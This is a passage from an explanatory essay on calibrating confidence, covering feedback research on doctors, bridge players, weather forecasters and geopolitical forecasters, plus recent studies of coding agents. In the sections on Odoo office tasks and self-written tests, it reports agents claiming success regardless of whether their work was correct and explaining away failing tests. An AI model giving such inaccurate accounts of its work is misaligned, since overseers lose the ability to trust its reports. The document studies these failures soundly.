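A developer doesn't have to ask the agent at all. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an agent will solve a task from public records of how other agents did on other tasks. They adapt item response theory, a method that test designers use to score exams, which gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. Then

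probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and one less lowers it to 27%.

Ge and colleagues estimate a new task's difficulty from its features. A language model grades the task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, and a regression fitted to past tasks converts the grades into a difficulty estimate. This is one answer to the reference-class problem, because the regression learns how much each feature matters and nobody has to pick a single class. The researchers also split an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions.

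| What is new | Test | AUC from agents' or models' success rates alone | AUC with task features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Whole test | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Whole test | GSO (speeding up programs) | 0.64 | 0.72 to 0.74 |

The predictions are weaker when the whole test is new, as we would expect when the reference class is less like the task being predicted.

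These figures aren't comparable with the lower AUCs, 0.53 to 0.64, that Kaddour and colleagues got by asking agents before they started on SWE-bench Pro tasks. Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, so predictions can raise the AUC just by ranking strong agents above weak ones, which is how success rates alone reach 0.66. A single agent's success rate is the same for every task, so it would give an AUC of 0.5. The best predictions also used the reference solution and the hidden tests, which nobody has before real work begins. With only the problem statement, AUC on new SWE-bench Pro tasks fell to about 0.72.

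The method requires a record of past performance, so a developer with a new language model must first run it on some tasks. The developer can then fit a regression that predicts success from the outside estimate and the agent's stated confidence. The weight on the agent's confidence serves as Kahneman and Tversky's fourth step. If that weight is close to zero, the agent's forecast adds little to what the task's features already show.

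## Finding outcomes that teach rather than mislead

Correcting a worker's confidence requires a record of which work turned out right, and that record can be misleading. Whether experience improves calibration therefore depends largely on which outcomes people see. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but a hiring manager never finds out how the people she rejected would have done. An agent that checks its work only with its own tests may count as a success what its user would consider a failure.

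### Outcomes that nobody sees

In 1978 the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth tried to explain how people stay confident in poor judgement after years of practice, an argument they summarise in a later review (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981). When people act on a judgement, the action often determines which outcomes they see. If a manager rejects an applicant, she can't learn that the rejection was a mistake. Her success rate among the people she hires depends on her skill, but also on how many applicants were good, what share of applicants she hired, and how much the job itself helped her hires succeed.

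Suppose two managers each interview 100 people and hire 20. Alice chooses no better than chance, but most of her applicants could do the job, and her company's training teaches half of the others to do it. Beth is a good judge of applicants, but she is filling a much harder job and her company offers no training.

| | Alice | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed without training | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
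| Hires who would succeed without training | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Further hires rescued by training | 4 | 0 |
| Success rate among hires | 80% | 40% |
| Rejected applicants who would have succeeded without training | 48 of 80 | 12 of 80 |

If Alice was 80% sure of each person she hired, she looks perfectly calibrated. Beth looks like the worse judge, although her hires were nearly three times as likely to succeed as the people she turned down. Neither manager ever sees the last row, which contains the evidence for this.

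Suppose Alice also gave each of the 80 rejected applicants a 20% chance of success, but 64 of them would have succeeded if the company had hired and trained them. Her Brier score is 0.16 on the people she hired and 0.52 on the people she rejected, or 0.448 overall, far worse than the 0.25 she would have got by always saying 50%. Beth could also improve her success rate by hiring only her five favourites instead of 20 people, without becoming a better judge.

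Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found a wide range of conditions in which people would learn to be overconfident in poor judgement and stay that way. People make this worse by seldom looking for evidence against their beliefs.

Getting the missing outcomes can be expensive. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps only because of the service. To find out, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the others well. He would lose money if his original judgement was right, so he might prefer not to run the experiment even if he understood the problem.

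### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later called settings like these "wicked", because their outcomes are missing, late or distorted, so people can learn the wrong lesson from experience. In a "kind" environment, outcomes are prompt, complete and representative, so people learn from their mistakes. His best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for spotting typhoid before other doctors could. He felt patients' tongues and then predicted which of them would develop the disease. He was nearly always right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

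*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015) gives a more general definition. People learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, and the environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches closely. On this definition, even accurate outcomes can mislead if they come from the wrong cases. For example, a developer might accurately record an agent's results on hundreds of short tasks and then use the record to decide whether to trust the agent with a long one.

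### Valid cues and clear feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts who make good decisions quickly. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes several years of trying to settle their differences over when to trust a professional's intuition. They had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it.

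The first condition is that the environment contains valid cues, meaning observable things that have a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but public information about a company gives almost no sign of what its shares will do, because the price already reflects it. The second condition is enough practice, with fast and unambiguous feedback. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe a consensus on both conditions since the 1990s. They add that people stop improving if their practice never challenges them, so 10,000 hours of elementary medical cases won't prepare a doctor for difficult ones.

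Experts may use valid cues without being able to name them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that premature babies were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found a range of signs, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults.

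Kahneman and Klein asked when judgements are accurate, but calibration is easier to achieve than accuracy. Discrimination requires valid cues, whereas calibration mainly requires people to know how often they have been right when they felt equally sure. They can learn this from feedback even in a field where little is predictable.

People in unpredictable fields often feel sure of their judgments anyway. Kahneman and Klein say this is because confidence depends more on how well the information fits together than on how good it is. Kahneman experienced this in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt that he understood each new candidate. The feedback he got was clear, but like the students who recalled their past deadlines, he didn't apply it to the case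 in front of him.

Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about how often professionals' intuitions are unskilled. Klein was thinking of engineers and weather forecasters, who usually refuse to judge matters outside their own field, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer for their mistakes. Kahneman was thinking of people who are skilled at one task and carry their confidence over to another. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced.

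Kahneman and Klein also had different attitudes to replacing judgement with formulas. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judges in 63 and lost in 8, with no difference in the rest. Kahneman tends to see organisations' resistance to formulas as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt that the formulas are much use. Both thought their sharpest differences were emotional.

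### Bridge players

The card game bridge meets both conditions. Two pairs of players bid against each other, and the winning pair commits to a contract to take at least a certain number of the 13 tricks. The players can see their own cards and have heard the bidding, so they have valid cues but no certainty. A few minutes later, everyone at the table knows whether the contract succeeded.

In 1987 the psychologist Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur bridge players to estimate the probability that a contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and the amateurs were overconfident.

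The amateurs also got prompt, clear results, so a kind environment isn't enough by itself. They had less practice, and they may have thought less about the odds, which serious players study. People who already judge contracts well may also be more likely to become experts, in which case practice explains less of the difference between the groups.

### Doctors and the probability of disease

In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead published a study of doctors at a clinic who examined 1,531 patients with a cough and estimated each one's chance of having pneumonia. The patients had chest X-rays whether or not the doctor suspected pneumonia, so the researchers had the outcomes that doctors normally miss. Only about 3% of the patients had pneumonia. Among patients whose chance the doctors estimated at nearly 90%, roughly 20% had it.

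The doctors were badly calibrated but had some discrimination. Patients to whom they gave higher estimates were more likely to have pneumonia, and they had a sensible idea of which symptoms predicted it better. A patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia was about seven times as likely to have it as the average patient with a cough, so the doctor's concern was informative even though the estimate was far too high.

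A more recent survey, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), found overestimates for several diseases. In it, 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read four cases and estimated the probability of disease in each before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of doctors worked out the correct ranges from published research. The table gives the median estimates, with the correct ranges in brackets.

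| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (chest X-ray) | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer (mammogram) | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart (exercise test) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection (urine culture) | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

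Much of the error was in the estimates participants made before the test. In the pneumonia case, their median estimate before the X-ray was 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A positive X-ray should multiply the odds by about 2.6, which gives 91%, close to the 95% participants reported. Someone who started from 33% and multiplied the odds by the same amount would have ended at 56%. Similarly, a correct reading of a positive mammogram would raise an estimate of 5% to between 41% and 63%. Participants did misread the exercise test, however. A positive result should have raised their estimate from 10% to about 20%, but they said 70%.

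Experience made little difference. About half the participants were residents, with a median of 1.5 years in practice, and the rest had a median of 11 years. Fully trained doctors gave somewhat lower starting estimates than residents did for breast cancer and heart disease, but a higher one for pneumonia (85% versus 80%).

These were written cases, so there were no real patient outcomes to compare with the estimates. Many participants worked in teaching hospitals, where patients are more likely to be seriously ill, and that may have raised their estimates. Some weren't used to giving probabilities, and one participant told the researchers that estimating them "isn't how you do medicine".

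### What goes wrong in the clinic

The main problem is more likely to be the feedback doctors get than a lack of valid cues. Kahneman and Klein class medicine as an environment of fairly high validity, and the clinic doctors' estimates did rise with the true risk. In Morgan and colleagues' study, 73% of participants said they would give antibiotics for pneumonia even after a negative X-ray. Many patients with a cough would recover without antibiotics, but if a doctor has prescribed them, the recovery makes the diagnosis look correct.

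Doctors are more likely to hear about a missed illness than about an unnecessary treatment. If a doctor sends a patient home with pneumonia, the patient may come back much sicker, and the doctor will remember it. A patient who took antibiotics for a virus rarely comes back to complain. Even a doctor who learned perfectly from this experience would raise her estimates of how likely pneumonia is, because most of the mistakes she hears about are estimates that were too low.

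In defence of the doctors, it is often right to act as if a serious disease were likely. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia does M units of harm and treating someone who doesn't have it does T units. If the probability of pneumonia is p, treatment is the better choice whenever

p × M > (1 − p) × T, which is the same as p > T / (T + M).

If missing an infection is nine times as harmful as prescribing unnecessarily, the doctor should treat anyone whose chance of infection is above 10%. The correct range after a negative X-ray was 10 to 19%, so the 73% of participants who would still have prescribed may have decided reasonably. Morgan and colleagues suggest that participants' estimates for infections may have been high because doctors often rightly give antibiotics when the likelihood of infection is only moderate.

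This argument justifies a low threshold for treatment, but it doesn't justify reporting a high probability. A doctor can say 15% and still prescribe. If she says 50% because a miss would be serious, and a colleague then applies his own margin for safety, they have counted the same harm twice. The argument also can't explain the answers to a purely arithmetical question in the survey. The question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill, but the median answer was 95%.

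An AI developer can ask an agent only how likely its patch is to work, and decide separately how low that number must be before a person reviews the patch. For software that controls a pacemaker, even a well-calibrated 97% might be low enough to require a review.

### Code that runs and does the wrong thing

Coding agents get some feedback that is as prompt and clear as the result of a bridge hand. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message. But a program can run without errors and still do something the user didn't want.

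In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested agents on office work in Odoo, software that companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. The agents, built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote code to carry out tasks for an invented company. In one task, they had to fill two orders for office chairs on time and within the customers' budgets while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A checker that the agents couldn't see then compared the company's database with the correct result.

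With Claude, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, but both models did worse as the researchers added constraints. In one case, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database recorded each vendor's country, but the agent selected vendors by looking for words like "American" or "Northern" in their names. The code ran without an error. The agent almost always reported success, whether its work was right or wrong.

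Ivanov and colleagues blame the difference in feedback. Odoo rejects badly formed requests at once, but it accepts poor decisions and breaches of company policy. They suggest that training on programming tasks has taught models to treat a task as complete once the code runs. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they don't say how often the agents' reports of success were false. Both models are also more than a year old.

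### Self-written tests

Agents can create more feedback by writing tests for their own code. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful those tests are, using ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In each of the 73 tasks, an agent built a software feature and then extended it in one or more stages, always working from its own earlier code. After each stage, hidden tests checked the new behaviour. The agents never saw the results, so any mistake an agent missed stayed in the code.

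The agent's last test of its own work passed in 74% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of the stages in which the agent's last test failed. If the result of the agent's own test were used as a confidence rating, its AUC would be about 0.52, as low as that of the review flags on the Canadian medical exam. Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed the hidden tests about equally often whether its own last test had passed (68.6%) or failed (68.1%).

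The outcome of the previous stage was far more informative.

| Hidden tests on the previous stage | Share of stages that passed the hidden tests | Share among stages that ended on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

After an earlier failure, about three in four passing self-tests gave false reassurance. The agents could have gone back and found the earlier mistake, but they never noticed it in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

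An agent's own tests are weak evidence partly because they can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. If an agent misreads a requirement, it may write code that does the wrong thing and a test that expects that same behavior, so the test will pass. The typhoid doctor made his predictions come true by infecting his patients, whereas this agent only sets the standard by which it judges the outcome.

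Wang and colleagues checked whether an agent could have known what the hidden tests required. They examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated requirement and seen its own tests pass, but had failed the hidden tests. The specifications explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet in 34 stages, and implied it in another 12. In the remaining 14, it followed from the existing code, so none of the 60 expectations was arbitrary.

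The agents also tended to explain away failing self-tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on one, the agent blamed the failure on something unrelated or on a fault already in the code. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage began, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of these explanations were probably correct, since 45% of the stages that ended on a failing self-test passed the hidden tests.

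Wang and colleagues didn't ask the agents how confident they were. But an agent that based its confidence on whether its own tests passed would have been almost as confident when it failed as when it succeeded. Training or correcting its confidence against those tests would make the problem worse, because by those tests it would appear to succeed at least 74% of the time, when the true rate was about 50%.

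### Checking a source of outcomes

Before using a set of outcomes to correct or train anyone's confidence, a developer or employer can ask four questions about it.

- Is it complete? The record should include work that the agent abandoned and work that a reviewer rejected. If testing all of it costs too much, the developer can test a random sample and weight the results. For example, if one in ten abandoned patches gets a test, each of those results should count ten times.
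- Is it prompt? People learn more easily from a result that arrives while they still remember the case. A model's developer can store each stated confidence until the outcome arrives, but a bug may not appear for months. Recent work will then look better than it is, and the developer may have replaced the model before the record is accurate.
- Is it independent of the worker? Someone who has read the specification, and hasn't seen the agent's code or its summary of what it did, should write the tests. Human reviewers should judge the work before they see the agent's confidence. A second copy of the same model is a doubtful judge, because it may misread the specification in the same way.
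- Is it representative? As with a baseline, the cases should resemble the work that lies ahead, including in length. Wang and colleagues' agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features, so a confidence level that was right for the first stage would have been more than 30 points too high for the finished feature.

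## Running a long training programme: weather and geopolitical forecasters

American weather forecasters and the volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament are among the best-calibrated people studied. Both groups gave probabilities for events with clear outcomes, and someone compared those probabilities with what happened. The weather forecasters had years of practice, but the volunteers were close to calibrated in their first month. Anyone who wants to copy either programme therefore needs to know which parts of it made people calibrated and which were just present when people were already calibrated.

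### Putting a number on the chance of rain

The US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was giving rain forecasts as percentages by 1920. In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters in Salt Lake City rated their confidence in their rain and temperature forecasts, with good results. Brier published his score in 1950, and meteorologists widely adopted it. Stallard, in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*, recounts these early efforts and reports a two-year trial at the bureau's Philadelphia office, which began in February 1963. Any office could copy the procedure:

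1. Define the event. "Rain" meant a measurable amount of rain or snow at Philadelphia International Airport during a set period, usually 12 hours.
2. Four times a day, have the forecaster on duty write down a probability for each period ahead, usually in steps of 10 points. The office discouraged 0% and 100% for all but the nearest period.
3. Record whether it rained at the airport.
4. Group the forecasts by stated probability and compare each group with how often it rained. Then score the whole set against the base rate, which was 22.5% for a 12-hour period according to 20 years of records.

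The table gives the results for two of the periods. The counts are rounded, because Stallard split forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring rows.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts 12–24 hours ahead | Share with rain | Forecasts 36–48 hours ahead | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 18 | 89% | 0 | – |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 1 | 0% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 2 | 100% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 10 | 70% |
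| 60% | 61 | 61% | 27 | 52% |
| 50% | 23 | 52% | 16 | 31% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 30 | 33% |
| 30% | 68 | 33% | 46 | 34% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 124 | 21% |
| 10% | 198 | 10% | 191 | 16% |
| Below 10% | 781 | 3% | 285 | 7% |

The forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead were almost perfectly calibrated. When forecasts were grouped by stated chance, every group up to 80% was within 3 points of how often it rained, and only the highest groups were somewhat overconfident. For the more distant period, the average stated chance (16%) was close to how often it rained (18%), but the forecasters rarely went above 60%. Their squared error was 41% lower than that of always forecasting the base rate for the nearer period, but only 5% lower for the more distant one. Most of this decline in skill was in discrimination. Stallard recommended steps of 20 points for most of the more distant forecasts, since the average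 forecaster couldn't distinguish finer differences.

Some of the apparent lack of discrimination came from the way the office checked the forecasts. One gauge can stay dry while a shower soaks most of the city. For five months, the office also checked its forecasts against ten weather stations, and the improvement over the base rate rose from 40% to 55%. (It changed the definition of rain at the same time, so the extra stations may not deserve all the credit.)

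In 1965 the Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began attaching rain probabilities to public forecasts nationwide. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

Allan Murphy, who had worked out how to split the Brier score, and Robert Winkler also tested how far this skill extended. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes three experiments at Weather Service offices.

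*Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports the Denver experiment in full. The four forecasters had an average of 26 years' experience, including nearly six years of giving probabilities. Two of them gave temperature ranges. Each first named a temperature that the day's high was as likely to exceed as not. He then divided the temperatures below it into two equally likely parts and divided the lowest part again. He did the same with the temperatures above it, dividing the highest part again. These five judgements produced one range with a 50% chance of containing the day's high and another with a 75% chance.

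The 50% ranges contained the actual temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. They were less than half as wide as ranges based on past records for the same month. By contrast, the ranges in the review that Plous cites were much too narrow.

The other two forecasters instead took a fixed range of 5 or 9 degrees Fahrenheit, centred on their best guess, and stated the probability that it would contain the temperature. They gave the 5-degree ranges an average probability of 60% and the 9-degree ranges 80%, but the ranges contained the temperature 46% and 66% of the time, so the forecasters were 14 points overconfident on both. Only two people used each method, so the difference in calibration might come from the people rather than the method. But all four guessed the temperature about equally well, so the fixed ranges probably were harder to judge.

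In St. Louis, 14 forecasters gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the area can't be lower than the chance at any gauge, and it should usually be higher than all of them, because a shower can miss a gauge. On 89% of occasions, forecasters gave the area the same chance as the gauge where they thought rain most likely. On another 8%, they made the error of giving the area a lower chance than that gauge. Years of practice at giving the chance of rain at a single point hadn't prepared them for a closely related question. A developer should likewise be cautious about assuming that an agent whose confidence is well calibrated for "this patch passes the tests" will also be well calibrated for "this patch breaks nothing else".

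### Outcomes, repetition, scoring or guidance

Weather forecasters learn the outcome every day, they answer much the same question every shift, and their offices score their forecasts. By the 1970s, they also saw a computer's probability of rain before issuing their own. Leftwich, in *Using Skill Scores to Assist Assessment of the "Man-MOS-Met Mix"*, calls such statistical forecasts the main objective guidance for rain probabilities. If forecasters only copied a well-calibrated formula, we could learn little about human judgement from their record.

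Murphy and Winkler's third experiment tested this with 15 forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle. Each forecaster studied everything except the statistical forecast and wrote down a probability, then looked at the statistical forecast and wrote down a final one. On average, they moved about a fifth of the way towards it. Someone who started at 40% and saw 70% would typically end at about 46%. Their final probabilities scored almost the same as their first ones. The statistical forecasts scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle.

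The forecasters might have relied on the guidance more if they had seen it first. But the Philadelphia forecasters were well calibrated several years before meteorologists developed this kind of guidance, so the guidance can't be the main explanation.

Formal teaching can't explain the weather forecasters' good calibration. In 1972, seven years after the nationwide probability forecasting programme began, Murphy and Winkler surveyed 689 Weather Service forecasters. In *Probability Forecasts* (1974), they reported enough confusion about what the probabilities meant that they recommended training in probability and statistics.

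The effect of scoring is harder to isolate, because none of these trials compared scored forecasters with unscored ones. Showing forecasters their own calibration does seem to help. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy and Daan, 1984) compares the first and second years of a trial at Zierikzee in the Netherlands. Such feedback proved effective there, although the forecasters had also gained a year's experience. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal) reports a laboratory experiment in which calibration feedback helped and outcome feedback alone did very little.

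That leaves outcomes and repetition, which weather forecasters always get together. The clinic doctors who estimated the chance of pneumonia also faced the same question repeatedly, but they normally didn't learn whether they had been right, and they were badly calibrated. This suggests that repetition isn't enough without outcomes. The Denver and St. Louis results suggest that learning from outcomes mainly improves people's answers to the question they have been practising.

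### The Good Judgment Project

World politics offers forecasters far less repetition than the weather does. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which five research groups submitted daily probabilities for world events. One group was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. After two years it was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

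*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the project's first three years. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Nearly all had degrees, 26% had doctorates, and 83% were men. Anyone who stayed for a year and made at least 25 forecasts received $150 or $250.

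IARPA wrote the questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. It wanted questions that clear rules could settle, usually within a year, and it avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. Four or five new questions opened most weeks. Forecasters had to give a probability to every possible outcome, adding up to 100%, and could change their numbers until the question closed. The project calculated a Brier score for each day's forecast and averaged them, so forecasters scored better if they were right early. A leaderboard ranked the forecasters. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of their group or team, so people had a reason to skip questions if they expected to do worse than the others.

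The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without training. Team members shared information, explained their forecasts and criticised each other's reasoning, but they didn't have to agree on a forecast. The training took an hour or less and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common biases, including overconfidence. Trainees also took a quiz, rated their confidence in their answers and saw how accurate they had been. Later versions added advice on updating forecasts and on analysing politics, such as finding out who holds power and what they want.

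After each year, the project promoted the top 2% of forecasters from each group to a separate group of "superforecasters". The results below exclude the forecasts they made after their promotion.

### What training and teams changed

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compares the Brier scores of trained and untrained people over all four years, using Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

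| Year | Untrained people | Brier score | Trained people | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, although it was 12% in the second year. That is a large gain for an hour of training. Moore and colleagues report on confidence and accuracy in the first three years.

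| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overconfidence averaged 2.1 points across the four groups (the paper's abstract gives 3%) and less than 1 point among people who had both training and a team. Training reduced overconfidence mostly by lowering confidence, while teams reduced it mostly by raising accuracy. Overconfidence was worst in forecasts made with certainty. These made up 7.8% of all forecasts and were right 84% of the time, and they were least accurate when made soon after a question opened.

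Reducing overconfidence can explain only a small part of the improvement in Brier scores. Confidence that is always 4.3 points too high adds 0.043², or about 0.002, to a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.004 on the scale Chang and colleagues use. Trained people beat untrained people by 0.02 to 0.05. Training had little other calibration error to remove, because the overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal even for untrained people working alone. Most of the gain was therefore probably in discrimination.

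The first year's results are consistent with this. A third group was trained instead to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. Its Brier scores were 11% better than the untrained group's, but Moore and colleagues report that this training had no effect on overconfidence.

Some of the gain seems to have come from extra work. Trained people updated their forecasts more often, especially in the third year, when they made 4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9 for untrained people. Those who updated more also scored better. Chang and colleagues' analysis suggests that more frequent updating accounted for part of the benefit of training in the first and third years. A forecaster who checks the news more often has better information, whether or not she has become a better judge of her own uncertainty.

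An employer who copied the course to reduce overconfidence might therefore be disappointed, or might see a much bigger effect than these volunteers did. The volunteers were only about 4 points overconfident to begin with, whereas some of the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident by about 40 points or more.

### Volunteers, dropouts and experience

Random assignment makes the comparison between trained and untrained people fairly trustworthy, but it can't explain why all the groups did so well. Even untrained people working alone were only 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 in the review by Juslin and colleagues. These people had volunteered to spend hours each week making forecasts for little money. Moore and colleagues doubt that age or education explains the result, since both predicted performance only weakly within the project, but they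 admit they can't say what does.

Dropout could also have distorted the estimated effect of training. Chang and colleagues counted only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year. In three of the four years, fewer trained than untrained people met that threshold. If the groups started out equal in size and training discouraged the weaker forecasters, training would look more effective than it was. Moore and colleagues included everyone who made at least one valid forecast and still found less overconfidence among trained people, so dropout is unlikely to explain that result.

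It's also unclear which parts of the course helped, because everyone who took it received all of them. In the fourth year, trained people ticked boxes to show which principles they had used to explain a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes (the outside view) had the best scores. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and they may have used comparison classes on questions that resembled many past cases and were already easier. Post-mortems were associated with the worst scores, presumably because people write them after a bad forecast.

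Experience made surprisingly little difference. Average confidence was already close to accuracy in the first month, at 59% and 57% respectively. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference in calibration between people in their first, second and third years. Chang and colleagues likewise found that having taken part before did not by itself make returning forecasters do better than new ones. Promotion had removed some of the best people from the returning groups, but probably too few to hide a large improvement. The benefit of the training lasted all year, perhaps because regular scores reinforced it.

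Calibration in this project also described the group more than any one member. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, so that person's measured accuracy is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Overconfidence varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of more than 9 points among those working alone, and training did not reduce that spread. Much of the spread must be luck, and a manager would need several times as many outcomes to tell whether one analyst is calibrated.

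### The cost in outcomes, and forecasting without feedback

In the fourth year, volunteers spent about four hours a week on forecasting, or roughly 150 hours each over a nine-month season. The training took at most one of those hours, so nearly all their time went into researching questions. IARPA also had the work of writing the questions and establishing the answers.

Weather outcomes take much less effort to collect. The Denver forecasters took about half a year to complete 30 or so shifts on public forecasting duty. At three rain periods per shift, that comes to around 180 outcomes a year, or about 1,000 over the six years they had been giving probabilities. They made these forecasts as part of their job, and a rain gauge recorded the outcomes. A developer can collect 1,000 outcomes from a coding agent far sooner, but only if the tests are as trustworthy as the gauge.

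Neither programme included a group that forecast for years without learning the results. The nearest comparison for the Good Judgment Project is the political experts in Tetlock's earlier study, who had no training in probability, no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback. According to Moore and colleagues, the experts were 12 points overconfident on average, and more than 20 points on long-range forecasts in their own fields. But on short-range forecasts outside their fields, they were only about 3 points overconfident, much like the project's volunteers. The project's questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and it did not select its volunteers for expertise in the topics. These two conditions may therefore explain as much of its good calibration as the feedback does.

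## Choosing the form of feedback and checking what it changed

An employer or developer with a trustworthy set of outcomes still has to decide what to show the worker. Psychologists distinguish three forms of feedback. Outcome feedback tells people whether each answer was right. Performance feedback gives them a summary of how their confidence compares with their accuracy. Environmental feedback teaches them facts about the task that help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

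The worker in the opening example submitted 100 pieces of work and rated each one 0.9 or 0.6. Outcome feedback would be a list of the 57 submissions that worked and the 43 that failed. Performance feedback would be the share that worked at each rating, which was 75% for those rated 0.9 and 30% for those rated 0.6. Environmental feedback might be a warning that changes to a certain part of the code usually break something else.

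### What a better Brier score can hide

Performance feedback is enough for the worker to fix their calibration without learning anything about particular submissions. Replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.30, as described earlier, lowers their Brier score to 0.1965 but leaves their discrimination unchanged.

A cruder fix is to subtract 21 points, the worker's average overconfidence, from every rating. The table compares both fixes with a real gain in knowledge, in which the worker learns to recognise 10 of the 15 failures they had rated 0.9 and rates them 0.6 instead.

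| Change | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error | Discrimination | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 0.0495 | 0.0486 | 0.72 | 0.246 |
| Relabel both ratings | 0 | 0 | 0.0486 | 0.72 | 0.1965 |
| Subtract 21 points from every rating | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.0486 | 0.72 | 0.202 |
| Recognise 10 more failures | 18 | 0.0648 | 0.1089 | 0.84 | 0.201 |
| Recognise 10 more failures, then relabel | 0 | 0 | 0.1089 | 0.84 | 0.136 |

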